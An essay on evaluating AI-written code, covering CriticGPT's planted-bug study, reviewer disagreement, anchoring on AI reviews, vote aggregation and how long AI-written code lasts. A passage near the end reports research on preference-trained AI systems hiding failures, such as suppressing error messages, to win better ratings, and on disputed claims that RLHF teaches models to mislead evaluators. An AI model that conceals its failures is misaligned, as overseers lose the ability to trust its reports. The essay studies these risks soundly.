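Maintainers judge code to decide whether to merge it. AI developers collect similar judgements to train models, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. The method relies on people being able to judge an answer more quickly and easily than they could write an ideal one.

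Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also reinforces whatever mistakes the judges overlook. Suppose one answer contains the discount function with the faulty comparison and good names, and another has the correct comparison but poor names. If the judges miss the fault, they will prefer the first answer, and training will reward code like it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) calls this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because better models make subtler mistakes, which people find harder to spot.

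### What CriticGPT caught

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried to help the judges by training a version of GPT-4, CriticGPT, to review ChatGPT's code. It receives a request and an answer, and writes comments that each quote the passage they concern. In one example, the request was for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer contained a check like this:

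```python
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access is not allowed.")
```

A check that only tests whether a file's path begins with `/safedir` would also accept a file in `/safedir_private`. CriticGPT pointed out this weakness but overstated the severity of other issues in the same answer.

Training CriticGPT required code with known bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also had an existing AI critic review the code, and were supposed to keep a bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the faulty code, and these rankings were used to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

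For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task. They could run the code, consult documentation and decline tasks. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

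The contractors spent several times as long as the reviewers in most of the detection experiments described earlier, so haste can't explain their results. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless mainly blame shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. If anything, the AI critics were at a disadvantage, because the contractors had selected bugs that a critic had missed at least once. Ordinary ChatGPT still did better than the contractors, even though, unlike CriticGPT, it had not been trained on bugs of this kind. However, the contractors were not the best reviewers available, and the team thought that some people could surely beat the models.

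The advantage was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. A person had already noticed each of these bugs, so they were probably easier for people to find than ChatGPT's other mistakes.

### When do raters agree about a critique?

Raters agreed much more on whether a critique had caught a specified bug than on the other qualities measured. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side and answered questions about each on a seven-point scale. When a contractor had planted a bug in the code, raters also saw the description the contractor wrote while inserting it. McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on four of the questions using Krippendorff's alpha.

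| Question about the critique | What the rater has to work out | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out this particular bug? | Whether two descriptions match | Much the highest |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problem? | Every severe problem in the code | Lower |
| Does it report a problem that doesn't exist? | Whether each reported problem is real | Lower |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | Which problems are worth raising | Lower |

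Raters are given most of the answer to the first question. For example, if the reference bug is "orders of exactly 100 get no discount" and a critique recommends changing `>` to `>=`, they have little to disagree about. To answer the second question, they have to review the code themselves, and reviewers miss defects.

Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for real ChatGPT answers that had received low ratings and had no reference bug. They agreed significantly more on code with planted bugs, where they had a description of the fault. The description probably helped by giving them the same thing to look for. But the two sets of code also differed in other ways, and planted bugs tended to be more severe than natural ones, which may have made the better critique more obvious. A cleaner test would have had raters compare the same critiques with and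 without the description.

These results suggest that reviewers come to agree on a functional defect once someone has identified and explained it. They don't show that reviewers find the same defects unprompted, and the contractors who wrote critiques without a description missed many of the planted bugs.

Even the evidence that raters agree on verdicts is limited. They knew that someone had planted the reference bug, so they didn't have to decide whether it was real. The question of whether a critique reported nonexistent problems is closer to a verdict on an alleged defect, and raters agreed less on that. However, a critique usually makes several claims, and disagreement about one of them is enough to change the answer.

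Low agreement may also make human judgements less useful for training. McAleese's team trained some critics only on comparisons of unmodified code, where raters agreed less, and these critics did much worse in automated tests. The team suspected that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model.

### The cost of catching more bugs

AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT did this less often than ChatGPT, but both models invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

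A critic that makes more claims will usually catch more real bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest total:

reward-model score + weight × number of passages commented on

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while another scores 1.4 and comments on five. With a weight of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher, but a weight of 0.3 reverses the order, with totals of 2.6 and 2.9. The team did not know which weight would produce the best training data.

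The same conflict between reducing false alarms and catching faults arises with faults that have already done damage. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, traced faults that had cost a large video company money back to the code changes that introduced them, then measured how many AI reviewers caught. With the largest model they tested, having the model re-examine its own comments cut the average false-alarm rate from 88% to 75%, but also reduced the share of faults caught from 31% to 20%. With another model, this step reduced false alarms slightly without losing any faults. Both were 2024 models, so the percentages are out of date, but filtering comments can still remove true findings.

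OpenAI later chose to accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer built into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose a comment would save an hour if correct, takes five minutes to check, and does harm equivalent to another ten minutes if false. With a 50% chance of being correct, it saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. With a 10% chance, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. A comment about a typing error that would save only two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

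False alarms can be more acceptable during training, because an automatic check that scores a model's code can raise many of them without wasting a developer's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer that people use and the checker used in training as separate systems.

### Do people judge code better with a critic's help?

People who worked with the AI critic CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Contractors received a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems, though more than critiques by people working alone.

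The contractors' main contribution therefore seems to have been removing false claims. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones in 63%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these results provide no evidence that raters valued the human editing.

Preference and comprehensiveness are also indirect measures, since raters often disagreed about both. McAleese's team ran a more direct test with difficult problems like those in programming contests. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed them, and had 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices.

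The team attributed this result to having generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but sampled only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search among 28 candidates. A better critic or letting people run the code might have helped. Still, this was the study's only direct measurement of whether critiques led people to the right answer, and it is a reason not to assume that a fuller list of problems leads to a better decision.

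#### The "flawless" answers

Another result appears to show that critiques reveal many errors people had missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged the reported problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

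The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had reported a problem in a quarter of all answers, the 24% would amount to 6% of the total, no more than a second person found unaided. If it had reported one in every answer, the critiques would have revealed problems in four times as many answers. McAleese's team does not report how often the critic reported a problem.

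The critiques may also have persuaded some contractors to lower ratings that were correct. Even so, the result suggests that the critic could help direct human attention, because people found serious problems in about one in four of the answers it picked out.

#### Short answers and larger programs

The code in the study was short, and no task involved several files or a whole project. The answers with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). The study focused mostly on faults that a critic can point to in one place, but a real fault may depend on many parts of a program.

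Trębacz and colleagues judged CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday use. Their newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code. With GPT-5, these abilities helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. This removes one major limitation of the 2024 CriticGPT study, but the team did not repeat that study's test of whether people chose the correct program more often.

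### What do AI reviewers catch and miss?

AI reviewers and human reviewers mostly raise different points about the same code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) collected 447 human comments recommending improvements to Java and Python pull requests, then had ChatGPT-4 Turbo review the same files. ChatGPT made only 10% of the same recommendations, or 23% including cases where it identified the same issue but was vague or proposed a different solution.

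The type of problem made little difference to how often ChatGPT matched the comments. It matched 8% of those on refactoring and about 10% of those on design principles. It caught a few missing checks for empty values, but none of the faulty conditions, like the one in the discount function, that human reviewers had noticed. It sometimes lacked necessary context because it was given only one file at a time, but it matched fewer comments when given all the files in a pull request.

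Human reviewers also find different things from one another, so a low match rate doesn't by itself show that the AI reviewer was bad. In the German company's inspections described earlier, about 23% of a pair's combined findings came from both inspectors. If both inspectors had found equally many defects, each would have found about 37% of the other's. That is higher than ChatGPT's match rates of 10% or 23%, although the inspectors used a checklist and one of them had written the code.

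ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing a human had written. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of these and felt able to judge 269. They considered 115 meaningful (43%), 68 not meaningful (25%) and the other 86 too generic, such as requests to double-check the change. One of the meaningful comments concerned code that was supposed to shorten two long lists:

```python
if len(renewed) > 16_000:
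    renewed = renewed[:16_000]
if len(failed) > 16_000:
    renewed = failed[:16_000]
```

The last line, simplified here, stores the shortened list of failures under the wrong name. The human reviewers had missed this error, so the AI review added information. But the researchers hadn't worked on these projects, and the developers might have disagreed with some of their judgements.

#### Newer reviewers

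Current AI review tools differ widely in how often they report defects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared human and AI comments in 300 open-source projects. About 40% of AI comments reported defects, but the share was 99% for Cursor and 20% for Claude Code. More than 95% of AI comments either reported defects or suggested improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked authors to explain their decisions, requested tests and shared knowledge of the project. Questions seeking understanding made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code.

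An AI reviewer may struggle to replace human questions, which can reveal a mistaken purpose in code that works as written. Recent evidence from agents' instruction files is consistent with this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* reports that completeness and factual correctness accounted for 24.6% of human concerns but only 5.4% of AI concerns, while surface structure accounted for 2.8% of human concerns and 19.0% of AI concerns. The gap may be smaller for ordinary code, because reviewers can't run tests on an instruction file to check whether a rule is necessary or out of date.

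#### Do humans and AI agree on design?

Crupi's match rates show that people and ChatGPT seldom raised the same design points, but not that they would disagree about a point once someone had raised it. In one case, a change replaced a `Time` value with a `Duration`, and the human reviewer asked for the constant to be renamed from `..._TIME` to `..._DURATION`. ChatGPT had no comments on the change, but it might have accepted the suggestion.

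On a narrow question, a model can agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten tasks. One was to rate whether a variable's name fits its value. For example, `name` does not fit a variable that contains the number 2.5. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.49 between a person and a model.

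That question is far simpler than whether the shop needs a table of discount rates. Agreement also varied between the ten tasks, and none involved choosing between designs. The results suggest that a model can act as another rater when the criteria are clear, but they don't show that it agrees with experienced reviewers about architecture, and those reviewers often disagree among themselves.

### How often do developers act on AI comments?

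The answer ranges from under 1% to almost three-quarters, partly because researchers count different things.

| Data | What counts as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 open-source projects | The suggested code, or something close to it, enters the project | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Earlier large-scale analysis | Developers address the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
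| OpenAI's own reviewer | The author changes the code after the comment | 52.7% | not reported |
| Company deployment at Beko | Someone marks the comment as resolved | 73.8% | not reported |

The first row comes from Zhong and colleagues and covers only comments that included replacement code. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* cites the result in the second row. Trębacz and colleagues report the third, and Alenezi (2026) cites the fourth in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*.

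Developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about code improvements, compared with 53.7% and 59.2% of human suggestions. The gap between AI and human adoption rates therefore doesn't come from AI reviewers raising more matters of taste. However, people made only 616 suggestions about defects in this form, while AI tools made 33,019, so the human suggestions may have been unusually clear cases.

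Developers adopted a smaller share of suggestions from AI tools than from people, but about the same number in total. AI tools made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so these rates imply that developers adopted about 14,600 from AI tools and 14,500 from people. Developers had more than three times as many AI suggestions to consider, however. Adopted AI suggestions also came with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code, which could be a drawback or could reflect necessary checks.

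OpenAI's higher rate probably comes partly from its preference for fewer, more reliable comments. Its engineers work on a shared codebase and often have Codex make the fix, which makes comments easier to act on. Counting code changes made after a comment is also a looser standard than counting only adoptions of the suggested code.

None of these measures shows that a comment was correct. An author may ignore a real defect because it is unimportant, or change correct code because that is easier than arguing. Alenezi warns that marking a comment as resolved doesn't prove that anyone has fixed the problem. For example, if a reviewer notices that a function wrongly accepts a quantity of −3, the author might block negative numbers but still allow zero, which is also invalid. A later change elsewhere could let negative numbers through again.

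Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. In artificial histories of small Python programs, the rule wrongly marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the versions that still contained it. This shows why an adoption or resolution rate can't be used as the rate of defects fixed, though the 72.9% figure isn't an estimate for real projects.

### Does AI help add evidence or anchor the reviewer?

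A second reviewer adds the most when the first hasn't influenced them. An AI review shown at the start can anchor human reviewers, who then start from its findings and don't look far beyond them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that people make when they rely too much on automation. They may follow wrong advice, such as accepting an invented bug, or overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

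The best direct evidence comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, an experiment in which 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a ChatGPT review in another third, and started from a complete list of the planted problems in the rest. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone.

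If ChatGPT's findings had been independent of the developers', the two together should have found more problems. A developer who finds 50% of the problems and an AI reviewer that finds 42% would together find about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58), assuming all problems are equally hard to spot. The actual result could mean that ChatGPT found only problems the developers would have noticed anyway, but the places where developers commented suggest that the AI review also narrowed their search.

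Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. Individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in both groups, so developers with the AI review must have commented on the same lines as each other more often. These developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average and reported more problems per review, 11.8 against 7.7. But two other developers rated the extra problems as mostly minor. Their severity ratings agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.32, although they rarely gave opposite ratings.

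The AI review didn't save time either, even when it listed every planted problem, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. The programs were small, and ChatGPT has improved greatly since the study. A more accurate AI review would help developers find more problems, but it might also give them less reason to look elsewhere in the code.

#### More agreement with fewer defects found

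Anchoring on an AI review can make agreement between human reviewers misleading. Suppose a program has 30 defects, all equally hard to find, and Ana and Ben each find 15 of them independently. They will share about seven or eight, and together they will find 22 or 23. Suppose instead that both start from an AI review that lists 12 defects, and each keeps all 12 and adds three that the other misses. Each still reports 15, and they now agree on 12, but together they find only 18.

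Their overlap has risen from about a third to two-thirds. The capture-recapture formula from the section on overlap would give a total of 15 × 15 / 12, or about 19 defects, so Ana and Ben would conclude that they had missed only one defect when they had actually missed 12. The estimate is too low because the AI review influenced both lists.

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that such anchoring is hard to avoid through effort alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In code review, searching for a bug that the AI critic didn't list takes far more effort than approving its list.

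*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* therefore suggests showing the AI review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. The experiment didn't test this order, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research on other AI-assisted decisions in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Developers may dislike this order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, they generally preferred an AI review at the start to one available on request, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This preference doesn't show which arrangement helped them find more defects.

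#### When AI reviews AI-written code

The AI review may also not be independent of the code's author. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that were written by AI agents and had at least one AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. These figures don't measure exactly how often a model was the only reviewer of its own code, because people may also have reviewed the changes and different products can use the same model.

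A model that misunderstands a requirement while writing code may misunderstand it again while reviewing. The number of comments is a poor test of this because it doesn't show whether the comments were correct. For three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared, reviews of the product's own code had 58% to 65% more comments on average than reviews of other products' code, but mostly because a few pull requests had very many comments.

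OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs that this weakens the review. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written ones. The team considered the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in a separate test, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex-written code than in human-written code. The Codex-written code may simply have contained harder problems. The test could also have missed the most worrying shared blind spots, because its known problems came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer and so excluded any fault that reviewer had overlooked.

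## How should people evaluate AI-written code, given what they miss and dispute?

People who evaluate AI-written code need to handle missed defects and design disputes differently. Adding reviewers won't reliably expose a defect that is hard for everyone to see, so a team also needs another method, such as running the code. Reviewers who disagree about design may have seen everything that matters and still prefer different versions, and a single label doesn't show how their opinions were divided.

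A tally of votes doesn't show which of these problems a team has. Suppose six of ten reviewers prefer the first of two AI-written versions of the shop's discount function. They may like tables of rates more than chains of conditions. Or the first version may be neater but contain the faulty comparison, which only the other four noticed. Showing all ten the result for an order of exactly 100 would separate the two cases, because the six would change their minds only if they had overlooked the fault.

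### Why extra reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose each reviewer finds 40% of the defects in a program. If all the defects are equally hard to find and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers together miss 0.6³, or 22%, of them. Now suppose half the defects are easy, and a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each one, while the other half are subtle, and the chance is 10%. Each reviewer still finds 40% on average, but three reviewers together miss (0.3³ + 0.9³) / 2, or 38%, of the defects.

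| Reviewers | Left unfound if all defects are equally hard | Left unfound if half are easy and half subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |

Almost all the defects that ten reviewers miss are subtle. Because some defects are harder to find than others, capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists, gives estimates that are too low. Comparing the lists therefore won't reveal how many defects the reviewers missed.

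If the team kept only the defects that at least two of the three reviewers report, it would miss a subtle defect 97% of the time, compared with 73% if it checked every report.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general result. Let *m* be the chance that one review misses a particular defect. If a team reviews the code twice in the same way, the share of defects it misses both times is:

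(average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find, so a second review nearly always adds less than independence would suggest. For two different methods, A and B, the share that both miss is:

(average of *m* for A) × (average of *m* for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is negative if the defects that are hard for one method to find are easy for the other. Suppose a set of tests finds 70% of the subtle defects in the example above and 10% of the easy ones. One reviewer and these tests together miss 27% of the defects, which is fewer than three reviewers miss.

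Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. The table shows what different combinations would miss, calculated from how often the 27 readers and 36 testers in the analysis missed each fault.

| Methods | Faults missed | Expected if all faults were equally hard |
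|---|---|---|
| Two people read the code | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two people test it | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reads and one tests | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testing was the weaker method on its own, but it made a better second check than another reading. Readers missed 70% of the faults in code that handled certain sections of track, while testers missed 29%, but readers did better on the other faults. The advantage of mixing methods was much smaller in one program than in the other, so a team can't assume that any two methods will complement each other this well.

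### What planted bugs and tests can check

A team can look for blind spots that all its evaluators share by mixing code with known bugs into their ordinary work and counting how many of those bugs they report. If nearly everyone misses the same few bugs, hiring more evaluators with similar training won't help much. The mix also needs unaltered code, because otherwise an evaluator who called every program faulty would get a perfect score.

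A detection rate measured with planted bugs is imprecise unless the team plants many of them. An evaluator who finds 8 of 20 has a detection rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The rate also applies only to bugs like the planted ones. Changing `>=` to `>` is easy, but it is hard to imitate an AI system's misreading of a requirement that runs through several files, and nobody can plant a kind of bug they have never thought of. Evaluators who know about the planted bugs may search harder than usual. Someone also has to make sure none of the bugs reaches customers.

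Running the code can expose a fault that nobody noticed while reading it, but a test covers only the cases its author chose. The faulty discount function passes tests with orders of 50 and 150. An agent that misread the rule as "more than 100" may also write a test that expects no discount at exactly 100, and its code will pass. Tests are a better check when someone else writes them from the requirements.

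*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined how often test results are wrong in SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training AI agents. Of 1,854 different patches that passed their tests, 26% were wrong, and another 37% were uncertain because the two families of AI judges did not both consider them correct. Wrong patches were common in both easy and hard tasks.

The tests also rejected correct work. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had tests with flaws of this kind, and in about half of these the tests required behaviour that the task description didn't specify. The flaws affected 74% of the tasks that the AI model had never solved, compared with 20% of those it had sometimes solved. Some tasks that look difficult may therefore just have bad tests. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems they checked, so the error is much more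 common in some collections than in others.

A team can use reviewers and tests to check each other. If a reviewer approves code that fails a test, or objects to the behaviour of code that passes, someone should find out whether the reviewer or the test is wrong before using either as a label.

### When reviewers disagree about design

Suppose 60% of competent reviewers would prefer the table of discount rates and 40% the chain of conditions. Two reviewers picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. A majority vote would favor the table 65% of the time with three reviewers, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101.

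Whether the bigger panel is better depends on why reviewers disagree. If the table is better and each reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising this, the bigger panel is right more often. But if the other 40% understand both versions and have reasons for preferring the conditions, the bigger panel only identifies the majority preference more reliably. The label "table is better" also doesn't distinguish a 60% majority from a 95% one. With a panel of three, all the reviewers would agree 28% of the time, hiding the split completely.

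#### Giving some reviewers more weight

A simple majority treats all reviewers as equally reliable. Dawid and Skene's method estimates how reliable each one is and weights their votes accordingly, without needing to know any of the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, describes four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from everyone's labels.
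2. Work out how often each rater departs from those estimates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the raters' error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right about alleged bugs 90% of the time, and that Ben and a third reviewer, Chloe, are each right 60% of the time. Ana reports a fault and the other two see none. If faults are as common as false alarms and the reviewers' errors are independent, the odds that the fault is real are:

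(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1

The weighted vote supports Ana with 80% confidence, while a simple majority would overrule her. Weighting votes is useful when the question has a right answer and the reviewers differ in skill.

Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy can yield little improvement over a majority vote. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) had three language models classify why developers had changed pieces of code, and compared the results with 618 human labels. Dawid and Skene's method, which applies this weighting, reached a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.71 for both a majority vote and the best single model. Weighting made little difference because the three models were about equally accurate.

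The method misleads when there is no single right answer, because it treats a minority opinion as an error. Suppose ten reviewers judge 50 pairs of programs in which one program uses a table and the other uses conditions. Six always prefer the table and four always prefer the conditions. The first round labels the table correct every time, so the estimated error rate is zero for the six and 100% for the four. The next round uses these error rates as weights and gives a probability of nearly 100% that the table is better, although the votes are still 6 to 4. The method also can't recover a defect that nobody reported.

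Schnappinger and colleagues used this method to give each Java class in their maintainability dataset one label. They based the starting weights on how quickly and consistently people had answered, and ignored professional experience because their industrial partners had found it an unreliable guide. For the class that two raters had judged in almost opposite ways, they acknowledged arguments for both positive and negative ratings on every question, but a single label leaves those arguments out.

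#### Reporting the split or asking the maintainers

The alternative is to report how reviewers split, for example that six of ten preferred the table, mostly because they expected the shop to add countries. Basile et al. (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue for keeping each rater's labels even in fields that people consider objective, such as clinical decision support. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) objects that majority votes treat disagreement as noise and silence minorities, especially on questions such as whether a text is toxic. With code, the outvoted minority may be the only people who noticed a bug, or the people who will have to maintain the code.

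Keeping every label also keeps disagreements that aren't meaningful. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) distinguishes questions that are too vague from questions on which reasonable people differ even when they fully understand them. Rewriting a vague question may remove the disagreement. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) also warns that disagreement doesn't always come from real differences in perception. Inattentive raters would produce a split too. Reports of a split should therefore include the raters' reasons and use enough raters. If 7 of 11 raters prefer the table, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all reviewers who prefer it runs from about 35% to 85%.

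A project's maintainers are better placed than a panel of strangers to evaluate code that will enter it, because they know its conventions and plans and will have to change the code later. Their decisions might still differ on another day. When METR had maintainers review human-written changes that their projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. Having two maintainers judge some of the same changes separately would show how much the decision depends on who is asked.

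A developer training a model for thousands of projects can't use one project's maintainers as the standard for all of them. Collecting reviewers' opinions from many projects, along with each project's conventions, would let the model learn that the right judgment of a piece of code depends on the project.

### What happens when developers train AI on these judgements?

When developers train a model on human preferences, the reward model commonly assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is:

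1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of raters prefer the table, the model learns a score difference of about 0.4. If the developer first replaces each group of eleven votes with the majority's choice, the table wins 75% of the time and the difference nearly triples to about 1.1, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

Careless mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the correct program, but raters click the wrong button one time in five. The correct program then wins 74% of comparisons instead of 90%. The score difference shrinks but still favors the correct program, so collecting more labels helps.

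More labels don't help when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose 40% of raters notice a faulty comparison and choose the correct program, while the rest choose the faulty one for its better names. A single rater would then choose the faulty program 60% of the time, and a majority of eleven raters would choose it about 75% of the time, so combining more votes rewards faulty code more often.

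If both programs in a comparison contain the same fault and nobody notices it, the reward model does not learn from that comparison to penalise the fault. Training may then improve names and comments while leaving the fault as common as before.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed preference training when raters see only part of what an AI system did. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees no errors may assume the installation worked, so hiding a failure gets a better rating than showing it. They proved that, under idealised conditions, if training falls short of the best real performance, the resulting system will make its results look better than they are, sacrifice some performance to make a good impression, or do both. A reviewer who overlooks a faulty line on the screen is in much the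 same position as the rater who never saw the error.

The theory that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people is stronger than the evidence that this happens when people rate code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that evaluators' false positive rate on programming problems rose by 18.3% after preference training, which means they accepted more wrong programs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of that paper's evidence to major bugs in its training setup. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They do not question the general theory.

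Developers can use tests to reward correct behaviour and ask people to compare only programs that pass, so that raters can't reward a fault that they miss but the tests catch. Programs that pass can still be wrong, however, as at least a quarter of the passing patches were in the SWE-Gym results.

### Could tests, AI review and later outcomes replace human ratings?

There is a good case for relying less on human ratings. In some experiments people miss most of the bugs, and in the CriticGPT study AI critics caught far more planted bugs than paid reviewers did. Tests can run on every change, and maintainers can fix the bugs that get missed. If AI-written code lasts as long as human-written code and needs repair no more often, asking people to score it may add little.

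AI judges can match people on some narrow questions. For *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) had to determine whether one pull request fixed a problem that an earlier one had introduced. Two people who judged 50 pairs of pull requests reached a kappa of 0.77, and an AI judge later reached 0.78 with one of them on other pairs. Ahmed and colleagues found that models tend to agree with people on tasks where different models agree with each other. When the task was to judge whether code matched a summary, they could replace half of one person's ratings with a model's most confident answers without significantly changing overall agreement.

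However, agreement with people is a poor test of how well an AI judge finds bugs, because a judge that matched human ratings perfectly would also miss the bugs people miss. A better test is whether it finds bugs planted in the code. An AI judge is most useful as a second method if it finds what people overlook, and such a judge should often disagree with them.

#### Does AI-written code last?

Later fixes measure quality more directly than ratings do. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days and found that 3.7% of those by AI agents needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of those by humans. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

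In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers changed or removed AI-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but after 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the AI-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied 215 projects in *Will It Survive?* and found no sign that AI-written code was disposable. In the table, a rate above 1 means developers changed AI-written lines sooner than human-written ones.

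| Study | Event | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Any change or removal | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Xia and Miller | Correction, mostly bug fixes | 1.49 |
| *Will It Survive?* | Any change or removal, each pull request counted equally | 0.83 |
| *Will It Survive?* | Any change or removal, each line counted equally | 0.91 (not significant) |

Small decisions about measurement can change these results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues analysed their data in 88 ways. In nearly every analysis, code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code or about as long. Code from Devin, which works more independently, usually showed no clear difference from human code, but it lasted longer in a few analyses and changed sooner in a few others. One pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines.

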